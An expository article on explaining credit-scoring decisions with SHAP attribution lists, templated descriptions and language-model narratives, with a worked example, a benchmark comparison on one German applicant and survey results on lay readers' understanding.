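# Explaining a credit-scoring decision: feature-attribution lists, templated descriptions and narratives

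## How a credit decision is turned into scores and then into text

A credit-scoring model uses data about a loan applicant to estimate how likely that person is to default, meaning fail to repay. A cut-off turns the estimate into a yes or a no. If the applicant or a bank employee asks why the answer was no, the lender often starts from a list of numbers showing how much each piece of data, such as income, debt or payment record, contributed to the estimate. The lender can present the list as a table or chart, use a program to insert the numbers into fixed sentences, or have a language model write them up as a short letter. These formats differ in how easy they are to read and how accurately they convey the numbers.

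### From application to decision

A feature is a piece of data that goes into the model. American lenders take most of their features from credit-bureau records. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) lists the usual ones: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts, the mix of account types and recent new credit. The lender or a vendor trains the model on past loans with known outcomes. For a new applicant, the model then returns a probability of default or a score on another scale, such as FICO's, which runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers.

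The lender turns the model's probability into a decision by choosing a cut-off. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or above, refuses everyone below 600 and sends the people in between for further analysis. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a case from a public dataset of German loans in which the model estimated the applicant's risk at 70% and the limit for approval was 25%. The limit is a policy choice, and the usual explanation methods leave it out. They explain the 70%, leaving applicants to work out what would have brought it under 25%.

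The traditional model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Lenders often present it as a scorecard, where each band of income or payment history carries a known number of points. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, notes that a lender with a scorecard can tell a refused applicant which bands pulled the total below the cut-off, and by how much. This explanation is exact because it uses the same points that the model adds up to produce the score.

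Lenders give up the ability to trace a score by eye in exchange for accuracy. A plain regression assumes that a feature has much the same effect for everybody, and FinRegLab describes several exceptions. A recent missed payment on a card that the borrower hardly uses signals less risk than one on a card in constant use. Risk may climb slowly with debt relative to income and then jump past some threshold. People who use a moderate share of their credit can be safer than both those who use almost none and those near their limit. A developer can build a few such patterns into a regression by hand, but machine-learning methods search for them automatically. The most common method in credit, gradient-boosted trees (such as XGBoost), adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. With hundreds of trees, no one can trace by eye how a given income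 led to a given risk.

How much accuracy boosted trees add over logistic regression depends on the data. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned versions of both models on 19 public default datasets. With a random split of the data, boosted trees averaged 0.785 and logistic regression 0.725. When the models scored each application on arrival, having trained only on loans already resolved, the averages were 0.753 and 0.717. The trees led on 11 of the 19 datasets, which is weak evidence of any consistent advantage. The researchers work for a company that sells credit AI, though this result does little to promote it. On their German dataset of 1,000 loans, which is closely related to the data used in several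 explanation studies, logistic regression was slightly ahead.

Better construction can also close the gap between simple and complex models. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports that a logistic regression using day-by-day credit behaviour reached an AUC of 0.8996, against 0.8940 for XGBoost, a difference that was not statistically significant. Still, the best-performing general-purpose models are becoming harder to interpret. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), boosted trees were the strongest conventional models, but TabPFN-3, a neural network pre-trained on tables in general, beat the best of them on 13 of 14 default datasets. Such differences matter commercially because about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and lenders will only take on people whose risk they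 can distinguish.

Some lenders keep the model simple enough for a person to follow. Others use a complex model and then run a separate procedure to explain its output, an approach called post hoc explanation.

### Attribution scores and SHAP

The most widely used post hoc procedure is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players in a cooperative game, treating the features as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff. Each feature gets an attribution score, a signed number for how far it moved this applicant's prediction from a baseline. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a reference group, such as all past applicants.

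Let $F$ be the set of the model's $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a subset $S$ have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline. With everything known, $v(F)$ is the prediction itself. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

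The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's score is therefore the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed to the model, taken over every order in which the applicant's features could be revealed one at a time.

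In any single order, the steps lead from the baseline to the prediction with nothing left over. Averaging over orders keeps the total, which gives the property that makes SHAP attractive for reporting:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_M$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the applicant and $\phi_0$ is the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of this kind, only one division has this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME, the best-known alternative, fits a simple linear model around the one applicant and can rank the features differently.

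The formula runs over every subset of features, which takes a lot of computation. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 24 features from the lending platform LendingClub, which have almost 17 million subsets. For tree models, a fast algorithm uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every subset. The software had split a category like home ownership into four yes/no columns (mortgage, own, rent, other), so Geng and colleagues added the four scores back together before ranking the features.

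### A worked example

Take a model with two yes/no features, high debt and a short credit history. It gives these risks of default:

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **No short history** | 10% | 30% |
| **Short history** | 15% | 55% |

The reference group consists of applicants with neither problem, so the baseline is 10%. The applicant has both, and the model puts the risk at 55%. SHAP has 45 percentage points to share out. With two features there are only two orders:

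| Order | Step for debt | Step for history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then history | 10% to 30%: 20 points | 30% to 55%: 25 points |
| History first, then debt | 15% to 55%: 40 points | 10% to 15%: 5 points |
| Average (the SHAP score) | **30 points** | **15 points** |

The scores sum to 45, as they must. Debt alone adds 20 points and a short history alone adds 5. The remaining 20 appear only when the two problems occur together, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two.

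If the applicant pays off the debt, the risk drops from 55% to 15%, a fall of 40 points, although the score for debt was 30. If the applicant had a longer history but kept the debt, the risk would drop to 30%, a fall of 25 points, although the score for history was 15. The falls are larger than the scores because fixing either problem removes all 20 points that the two problems produce jointly, while each score includes only half of them. The two falls therefore add up to 65 points, more than the 45 that the scores divide between the problems. With a cut-off of 25%, paying off the debt would bring approval and lengthening the history would not, but a reader couldn't work out either fact from the two scores alone.

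A feature's score therefore doesn't measure how much the output would improve if the person changed that feature. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is only one of the many steps that go into the average. They also give an example in which the score misleads about direction. A model with one input returns $2-(x-1)^2$, where higher outputs are better, and both the input and the output average 0 across the population. A person at $x=1$ gets the best possible output, 2, so their score is +2. The positive score and above-average input could lead the person to raise $x$ further, but any change from 1 makes the output worse.

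The scores also depend on the reference group. If the applicant and the model stay the same but the group contains equal numbers from each of the four cells in the first table, the baseline becomes 27.5%. Knowing only that debt is high gives an average of 42.5%, and knowing only that the history is short gives 35%. The scores are then 17.5 for debt and 10 for history. A different reference group can even change a score's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) describes a model in which one person's second feature has the value 4 and the output falls as that feature grows. The feature's score is −3 if its values in the population range evenly from 2 to 5, but +12 if they range evenly from 2 to 8.

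The choice of baseline therefore matters, but readers of the finished explanation rarely see it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021), a paper from J.P. Morgan's research group, argues that lenders who want the scores to help people improve their outcome need to choose the reference group with that goal in mind.

The scores also depend on how the program fills in unknown features. It can use values from the reference group regardless of the applicant's known features. It then runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years of credit history, and Kumar and colleagues object that the model's outputs for them are irrelevant to real cases. Alternatively, the program can use values typical of people who share the known features. Then a feature that the model ignores can still get a score, because it correlates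 with one that the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the uniqueness proof holds only once someone has made this choice, which the proof does not determine.

### From the list to sentences

This produces an attribution list of the features, the applicant's values and the scores, usually with the largest scores first. To turn the list into a description, the developer writes a template, which is a sentence with gaps, and the program fills them in. For example, the program might write, "The most important feature is high debt, which raised the estimated risk by 30 percentage points." The second feature gets the same sentence with its own name and number. The text will be dull, but it cannot contradict the list unless the program has a bug.

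A language model gets the feature-attribution list in a prompt, along with the prediction, an instruction and usually some background on the data. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* prompts for "an explanatory narrative" of why the decision came out as it did. The model then writes a narrative, which links the features into an account, whereas a description only lists them. Because the model chooses the words and the order, it can omit a feature, swap two ranks or give a contribution the wrong sign.

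A text is faithful to the scores if it names the right features and gives their direction, order and values correctly. A program can measure this by comparing the text with the attribution list. The narrative for the German applicant with the 70% risk got every sign, rank and value right.

Faithfulness to the model is a separate question of whether the explanation, including its scores, reflects how the model reached its output. The textbook chapter notes that an opaque model and its explanation are distinct objects, so the model can be right while the explanation is wrong. SHAP scores always add up, but their values depend on a particular assumption about the missing features. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated illegally when scoring realistic applicants but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates,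 so the scores looked fair. A narrative written from those scores could match the list perfectly and still give the reader a false picture of the model.

A smaller version of the same failure can occur in the worked example. The sentence "If you paid off your debts, your risk would fall by 30 points" is false, because the risk would fall by 40 points. An automatic check against the list may well pass it, since the feature, direction and number all match the list.

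### What a reader gets out of it

Readability is how easily the intended reader can take in a text. Comprehension is whether the reader can then answer questions about the decision correctly, and people who find an explanation easy may still get them wrong. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested comprehension online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, using a scenario about raising a credit-card limit. Some participants saw only a SHAP chart and a short note on its meaning. When the answer was in the chart, such as which two factors mattered most, they answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Other questions went beyond the chart, such as whether the predicted score would rise if one feature increased. The correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation", and participants gave it only 28.7% of the time.

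In earlier interviews with nine people, the researchers found that four took the sign of a feature's score to show which way its value should move. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be low and should be raised. These four people had read the chart itself correctly but made the error that the worked example warns against. When the researchers added a chatbot that explained the chart's limits and supplied the missing information, overall accuracy rose from 49.3% to 76.0%. People's ratings of how easy the chart was to understand did not change significantly, so a survey of perceived clarity would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

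Usefulness for a decision is a third property, and it depends on who is deciding. The refused applicant wants to know why, whether the lender's data are right, and what to change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) identifies similar purposes in the American rules that require lenders to give reasons, along with detecting discrimination. The list of scores is a fair start for explaining why. To check the data, applicants need the actual values, since they can only spot a wrong income figure if the explanation includes it.

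The scores are a poor guide to what a refused applicant could change to win approval. Cheon and colleagues took the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each refused applicant and tested whether changing any one of them alone could bring approval. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, 77.3% of the lists contained no such feature. The figure was 100% on the German data and 46.8% on a larger dataset of 120,268 borrowers. Even a perfect method would have failed for most refused applicants in the home-equity data, because only 41.0% could have won approval by changing a single feature and 22.2% could not have won it by any change at all. But SHAP's lists included a workable feature for only 22.7%.

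Even when changing a listed feature would reverse a refusal, the applicant may need to know how far to change it. In the larger dataset, an XGBoost model refused one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved the same person at 66% but refused them again at 55%. Most people would take the list as advice to reduce their credit utilisation, but this applicant could have spent money doing so and still been refused.

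In a lender like FinRegLab's example, the loan officer sees applicants who score between 600 and 700 and must decide how far to rely on the model for each one. The officer may know things the model does not, such as a new job, and needs some sign of when the model is wrong. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system for credit review, gives the reviewer SHAP values as evidence about the model and warns against reading them as causes of default. This approach is sound, but it leaves open whether the evidence helps. People tend to accept a model whose top features agree with their existing beliefs, and Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in which managers declared a model useful for that reason. They also cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues (2019), which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

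## One applicant's decision written in three formats

In 2026, researchers at the University of Antwerp published a benchmark of programs that turn attribution scores into text. They ran the programs on the same decision about one loan applicant, so readers can compare an attribution list, a templated description and a narrative line by line.

The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 Deutsche Marks over 24 months. Her record comes from the German dataset of 1,000 loans. The credit-scoring model, a random forest that averages the outputs of many decision trees, rated her a good credit risk. The model is weak, with an AUC of 0.67 on loans held back for testing.

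### The list

| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 |
| Duration | 24 months | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

A loan officer can see at a glance that the amount and the applicant's age mattered most, that they nearly cancel out, and that her sex had a small effect. But the list doesn't show whether a plus sign favours "good" or "bad". In a model with two outcomes, a feature that pushes towards "good" by 0.13 pushes away from "bad" by 0.13, so the same list with every sign reversed would be equally correct. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, dealt with this by giving the language model the scores for only one outcome and telling it to describe every contribution relative to that outcome.

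The explanation reverses depending on whether a plus sign means "towards good" or "towards bad". If it means "towards good", the loan amount was the only listed feature in the applicant's favour. The five scores add up to −0.09, so together these features made a good rating less likely, and the rating must have come from the baseline and from features further down the list. If plus means "towards bad", the amount was the only listed feature against her, and her age, rented home, loan length and sex all helped. Both versions are compatible with a good rating.

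The data favour the first reading. In this dataset, 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under were bad risks, against 27.2% of older ones, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) gives default rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. A model trained on these loans would normally treat being 22, and probably being female, as a sign of risk. This evidence is only suggestive, because a random forest can treat one person differently from the average of her group.

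The comparison by sex is especially doubtful because the documentation of the data contains errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, warns that sex can't be recovered from the records, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The "female" applicant may therefore have been a single man. The corrected code table in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the three housing codes as living for free, renting and owning, whereas the older documentation listed them as renting, owning and living for free. Someone labelled a renter was therefore probably living rent-free. The amount isn't a real sum of money either, because whoever released the data applied an unknown transformation that preserves only the order of the amounts. Any text written from the list will repeat these errors.

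### The templated description

The benchmark's templated description starts with the rating, a good credit risk. It then has one sentence for each feature, giving its rank and the direction of its influence. The credit amount is the most important feature and "has a positive influence on the prediction", age is the second most important and has a negative influence, and so on through housing and duration.

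The description doesn't make clear whether a positive influence is good for the applicant, because "the prediction" could equally be an estimated risk of default. Most readers will assume it is good, since the first sentence mentions a good rating. The ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. The first and second differ by 0.01, while the second is three times the third.

The description leaves out the applicant's values, so she couldn't tell from it whether the lender had her age wrong. It also lists only four features, omitting sex, which ranked fifth. Another version from the same template lists five and includes it. The developer's choice of how many features to list therefore determines whether the applicant learns that her sex counted.

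### The narrative

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, a method that gives a language model the attribution list and asks for a plausible, fluent story about the prediction. The benchmark ran this method with GPT-4.1. In the resulting narrative, the amount had the most influence and, though above average, might reflect an ability to repay. The applicant's youth could have raised concerns about a thin credit history but did not outweigh the positive signs. Renting mattered less. The 24-month term suggested a manageable repayment plan, and being female "did not significantly sway the prediction".

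The narrative is easier to read than the description and gives the applicant's values, so she could spot a wrong age or loan term. However, parts of it don't match the scores. It treats plus scores as favourable, and on that reading the loan term counted against her, yet GPT-4.1 presented the term as reassuring. Sex had the same score as the loan term, but GPT-4.1 dismissed it and concluded that the model had focused more on finances than on demographics. Age and sex together account for 0.15 of the 0.35 in total score size. The narrative would reassure an applicant about sex, which American lenders are not allowed to use, while a loan officer with the list would see that it had counted.

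GPT-4.1 also wrote a narrative of the same decision for Explingo, a system that normally has a language model imitate a few hand-written explanations. Here the researchers gave it rules for writing a narrative instead. In the narrative, the credit model "first noted" the requested amount, then weighed the applicant's age, and "finally" reached her sex. The narrative ends with a higher-risk classification, although her rating was good. It also has the amount and the rented home raising the risk and her age of 22 lowering it. This is wrong whether a plus sign means higher or lower risk, because age and housing both have negative scores and must move the risk in the same direction. GPT-4.1 may have had to guess the outcome, because *Explingo*'s sample prompt has places for the features and for what the model predicts in general, but none for the individual outcome. Another possible cause of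 such errors, suggested in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, is that language models reverse scores they find "counterintuitive".

GPT-4.1 also invented the order of events in this narrative, by presenting features ranked by size as a sequence in time. Each tree in a random forest tests features in its own order, and the forest averages the results, so the forest has no step at which it moves from the loan amount to the applicant's age. SHAP scores contain even less of a sequence, since each one is an average over every order in which the features could be revealed.

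| What the reader wants to know | Attribution list | Templated description | XAIstories narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Not in the list | Good credit risk | Good credit risk |
| The order of importance | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| The size of each effect | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a feature helped | Only if someone defines the plus sign | Implied, never defined | Implied, wrong for the loan term |
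| The applicant's data, to check them | If the list has a value column | No | Yes |
| Whether sex counted | Yes | Only in the five-feature version | Played down |
| Why a feature matters | No | No | Guessed |
| What would change the result | No | No | No |

The narrative gives the applicant the most usable text but the least reliable account of her sex and loan term. The list is the most useful format for the officer, provided that someone explains what the positive and negative signs mean. Neither of them can tell how close the decision was, because none of the formats includes the probability or the cut-off.

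### How templates work

The benchmark's templated texts follow the wording of TalkToModel, a system for asking questions about a model in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system produces an answer.

First, a language model translates the user's question into a command in a small programming language. For example, the command might select all applicants over 30 and return the features that matter most to their predictions. The software allows only valid commands. A second program then runs the command on the credit-scoring model. If the user has asked which features matter, the program calculates several sets of scores, using SHAP and four versions of LIME, and alters the features that each set ranks highest. It keeps the set whose top features change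 the prediction most when altered. Finally, the system puts the results into the template for that command and, if there were several commands, joins the sentences.

The language model therefore reads the question but doesn't write the answer. Slack and colleagues chose this design to keep invented information out of the answers, which they consider essential where the stakes are high. The first example that Martens and colleagues published shows the benefit. It describes a different German applicant, whom the credit-scoring model refused. The list gave the applicant's housing as "rent", but GPT-4 wrote that they lived in their own house. A template with a gap for housing would have copied "rent".

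A developer can also correct a template once, and the correction applies to every applicant. To fix the ambiguity about the plus sign, the developer could change the sentence to "Your age, 22, lowered the estimated chance that you will repay". With a language model, the developer can change the prompt but must still check each new text.

A system that answers with templates can still misread a question and give an accurate answer to a different one. The best version of TalkToModel's translator produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of test questions about the German credit data and 76.8% of questions about a diabetes dataset. Even so, when Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer questions about a diabetes model, the participants did better with TalkToModel than with a conventional dashboard. Of the questions they attempted, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1%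 with the dashboard. The questions were mostly lookups, such as which of two features mattered more for a patient. The test also compared a conversation with a set of charts, so we can't tell from it how much the templates themselves contributed.

The templated description of the German applicant's five features is stiff. It repeats the same phrase about a negative influence four times in a row, and nothing connects one feature with the next. The developer has to write a sentence for every kind of answer in advance, so a template has no wording for an unusual combination of features.

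### What makes a text a narrative

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, defined a description as a context-free presentation of the key features and a narrative as a story-like account that relates them to one another in context. One practical difference is that a sentence can be removed from a description without affecting the rest. Removing the sentence on housing from the templated text loses only the information about housing, whereas removing the sentence on age from the XAIstories narrative leaves the later comparison between renting and age without its background.

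The Antwerp benchmark lists four properties that a narrative should have:

- **Continuous structure:** the text has a beginning, middle and end, and the sentences depend on their order.
- **Cause and effect:** the text identifies mechanisms that explain why the system made the prediction.
- **Fluency:** the text avoids repetitive, list-like phrasing.
- **Lexical diversity:** the vocabulary is varied, with active verbs.

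The researchers turned the four properties into rules that a developer can add to a prompt, and into seven automatic metrics. Most of the metrics rely on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gave the $N$ successive words or word fragments the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, then

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 15 means that the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 15 equally likely continuations. Repetitive text has a low perplexity because the model can soon predict what comes next.

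The Continuous Structure Rate tests whether the order of the sentences matters. The program measures the perplexity of the text, shuffles the sentences and measures it again:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

If each sentence builds on the previous one, shuffling the sentences makes the text harder to predict and the rate goes up. In the benchmark's example, shuffling took a narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52, and a description from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. The description's rate is probably this high because its sentences rank the features as most important, second, third, and shuffling puts the ranking out of order.

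Five of the other metrics use a number $r$, which measures how quickly the text becomes predictable as the program adds it sentence by sentence. A low $r$ means the context builds up fast. Repetition also lowers $r$, so each metric divides $r$ by the square of another quantity, such as the share of distinct word pairs or the share of verbs. The table gives the scores for the same two example texts.

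| Metric | Calculation | Better | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency-Diversity Rate | (distinct word pairs)² ÷ ln PPL | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Continuous Structure Rate | Rise in PPL after shuffling | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Diversity-adjusted rate | $r$ ÷ (distinct word pairs)² | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Connectives-adjusted rate | $r$ ÷ (share of linking words)² | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
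| Cause-effect-adjusted rate | $r$ ÷ (share of causal markers)² | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined |
| Type-token-adjusted rate | $r$ ÷ (share of distinct words)² | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Verb-adjusted rate | $r$ ÷ (share of verbs)² | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The description's $r$ was lower, 0.13 against 0.15 for the narrative, so the narrative leads on the last five metrics because of the divisors. The description has no cause-effect score because it contains no causal markers, such as "because" or "therefore", so the calculation would divide by zero.

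### What the benchmark found

The researchers tested seven ways of writing explanations on six datasets, including the German credit data, with 30 cases from each. Two methods used templates and five used GPT-4.1. The researchers reported that the new metrics separated narratives from descriptions more reliably than standard measures of language quality, and that the XAIstories methods ranked highest overall.

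To show what is wrong with the standard measures, they wrote a text with no content, using sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." This text scored higher than the example narrative on the share of distinct word pairs (0.94 against 0.92), verbs (0.19 against 0.104) and linking words (0.13 against 0.096). It scored lower on distinct words (0.58 against 0.64), and its perplexity was only slightly worse (17.37 against 15.10). The measures count features of the wording, so a writer can score well with varied vocabulary and many linking words without explaining anything.

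The same trick works on at least two of the new metrics. The formula for the Fluency-Diversity Rate gives the meaningless text 0.31, the same as the real narrative. The meaningless text must also score better than the real narrative on the cause-effect metric, where lower is better. It has seven of the listed causal markers in 64 words, a share of about 0.11, and $r$ is always below 1, so its score can't be higher than about 84. The real narrative scored 222.57.

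The results for the German credit data are mixed too. The templated texts averaged 0.25 on the Fluency-Diversity Rate, well behind the 0.40 to 0.42 of XAIstories and the two methods whose prompts included the narrative rules. They also had the lowest Continuous Structure Rate, 0.18. But they beat all four GPT-4.1 methods that wrote several sentences on three of the seven metrics:

| German credit data (lower is better) | Templated description | GPT-4.1 methods |
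|---|---|---|
| Diversity-adjusted rate | 0.38 | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| Connectives-adjusted rate | 42.17 | 47.12 to 54.77 |
| Verb-adjusted rate | 8.93 | 12.45 to 15.79 |

The templated texts also scored higher on the connectives metric in three of the other five datasets, even though they are list-like and the metric was meant to detect narrative.

The overall ranking looks clearer partly because of how the researchers treated missing scores. TalkToModel and the original Explingo each write a single sentence, so six of the seven metrics do not apply to them, and the researchers ranked them last on those six. As a result, TalkToModel differs significantly on two metrics from the multi-sentence templated description, which uses the same wording but breaks the sentence up at each feature. The researchers also compared this multi-sentence version with the four multi-sentence GPT-4.1 methods on all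 seven metrics. Only 2 of the 28 differences were significant, both on the Fluency-Diversity Rate. With six datasets, the test can detect only large differences, so it may have missed real ones.

Adding the writing rules to XAIstories made no significant difference on any metric. The researchers attribute this to the XAIstories prompt already asking for a story. Explingo improved significantly on the Continuous Structure Rate with the rules, but it also did so when the researchers removed the one-sentence examples from its prompt without adding the rules. No metric differed significantly between these two versions.

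### Narrative quality and faithfulness to the scores

The seven metrics use only the text and a language model's predictions of it, not the attribution list, so they cannot detect a wrong sign, rank or value. If someone replaced "increased" with "decreased" throughout a narrative, the share of verbs and linking words would stay the same and the perplexity would barely change.

The German applicant is a good risk in one narrative and a bad risk in the other, yet XAIstories and Explingo with the narrative rules had the same average Fluency-Diversity Rate on the credit data, 0.42. That version of Explingo got the outcome wrong for this applicant but had the higher Continuous Structure Rate, 0.27 against 0.21. A lender choosing between the two methods on these metrics could easily pick the one whose narrative contradicts the decision.

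The lender would therefore have to check faithfulness separately and first. In the 2026 paper *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, for instance, a second language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and any mismatch with the SHAP table counts as an error. It makes sense to prefer the text that reads most like a narrative only among texts that pass such a check.

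Using the metrics as targets could also make texts less faithful. The cause-effect metric gives higher scores to texts with words such as "because" and "as a result", but the only causes in the attribution list are the features' contributions to the output. A language model can raise its score only by restating those contributions in causal language or by adding reasons that aren't in the list.

### Whether a narrative explains why

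The main argument for narratives in the Antwerp benchmark is that they address why the model made its prediction, while descriptions give only the prediction. This is hard to judge without knowing which "why" question the reader is asking.

A reader who wants to know which inputs affected the prediction can learn this more precisely from the list than from the narrative, because the list gives the size of each effect. The XAIstories prompt tells the language model not to use the scores in its text.

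A reader may instead want to know how the model combined the inputs. A second XAIstories narrative, written with the extra rules, attributes the good rating to the "interplay" of the applicant's financial and personal details. GPT-4.1 had no information about any interplay, because it received only the prediction, the applicant's values, the SHAP scores and a description of the data. SHAP scores divide any joint effect among the features, as with the 20 points that debt and a short history produced together in the worked example. To explain the combination, the lender would need to calculate the joint effects or run the model again with different inputs. It could then report the results in a template as easily as in a story.

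The third question is why a feature should be related to repayment. Only the narrative includes an answer, because in XAIstories the language model is prompted to suggest a reason for each feature's effect and to draw on outside knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these reasons assumptions and exclude them from faithfulness because they can't be checked against the SHAP table. Even a sensible assumption may have no connection to the model, which learned patterns from 1,000 loans without any theory of why people repay.

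The two German narratives suggest that the language model fits its reasons to whichever direction it has chosen. Given the same scores, GPT-4.1 wrote in one that youth might raise concerns about a limited credit history, and in the other that younger applicants "are viewed more favorably". It presented the same loan amount both as a possible sign of confidence in repayment and as the main reason for a higher risk. Both sets of reasons sound plausible, so a reader could mistake them for evidence about the credit-scoring model.

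Narratives may still help people understand a decision. Cedro and Martens cite research in which people without prior knowledge processed narratives faster and found them more engaging and persuasive. A persuasive narrative can mislead if it is wrong, but a connected account could well make the content of the list easier to absorb. Any such benefit would have to come from the selection and wording, since GPT-4.1's only information about how the model had treated this applicant was the prediction and the scores.

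## A test of whether narratives help lay people understand a credit decision

Only a test with readers can show whether the selection and wording of a narrative help anyone. Martens and colleagues ran four surveys for the 2023 paper that introduced XAIstories. In the last one, 68 lay people answered questions about credit decisions, half the time from a SHAP plot and half the time from a GPT-4 narrative. The narratives helped a great deal with one question, and much less or not at all with the others.

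### The instructions to GPT-4

The prompt first describes the dataset, its features and the outcome to predict. It then explains SHAP and gives the model's predicted class and whether that prediction was right. GPT-4 must write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction. The story must draw on the features with the largest absolute scores, explain only the most important ones, stay within eight sentences and finish with a summary. The prompt ends with a table of every feature's value and score.

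Martens and colleagues chose the length limit and the closing summary because research on science communication suggests that both make a narrative more persuasive. They then asked readers whether the narratives were convincing, so the surveys partly measure whether the prompt made the narratives persuasive, as intended.

The line about whether the prediction was right is also unusual, because a lender deciding on an application cannot know this before the loan has started. GPT-4 therefore wrote the test narratives with information it would lack in practice.

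### Three surveys of opinion

The first survey used pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. Each of 82 people wrote short explanations of six such mistakes and compared them with explanations by GPT-4. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4 which part of the picture had changed the classifier's answer when blurred. These were counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have altered the outcome. Of the respondents, 75.4% found them at least as convincing as their own. In the other version, the researchers told GPT-4 only what was in the picture and how the classifier had labelled it, and 66.8% still found the explanations at least as convincing as their own. A text can evidently persuade most people without any evidence of how the model works.

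In the journal version of the paper, Martens and colleagues add a survey in which over 78% of respondents found counterfactual stories about tabular data convincing. For a refused applicant, a counterfactual would be a change that would have led to approval, so these stories come closer to practical advice than stories based on SHAP. The survey figure doesn't measure whether readers understood the advice.

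The second and third surveys used SHAP narratives. In the second, 66 lay readers saw a case's features, the model's prediction and the narrative. In the third, 36 data scientists from the researchers' professional network saw the same material plus the SHAP scores and plot. Both groups judged whether the narratives were convincing and rated four statements about them. The data scientists rated the statements once for their own use and once with a general audience in mind.

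| Share who agreed | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrative is convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% | Not asked |
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Quicker to understand the prediction | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

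The lay readers had no scores to check the narratives against, so their 93.2% means that the narratives sounded right to them. A narrative with a reversed sign could have sounded right too. They also said they understood the prediction faster and more confidently with the narrative than without it, but the survey included no other explanation for comparison.

The data scientists, who could compare the text with the scores, were more critical. Only 14 of the 36 felt more confident in their own understanding, but 33 thought that narratives would make the general public more confident, a larger share than among the lay readers.

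Their written comments explain some of the gap. Eighteen saw a use for narratives in explaining individual predictions to people outside data science, and one thought they could help with writing a refusal to a customer. Six saw little added value, mostly because the narrative repeated the plot. Five objected that the narratives rest on assumptions that may be wrong, and one wrote that the narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

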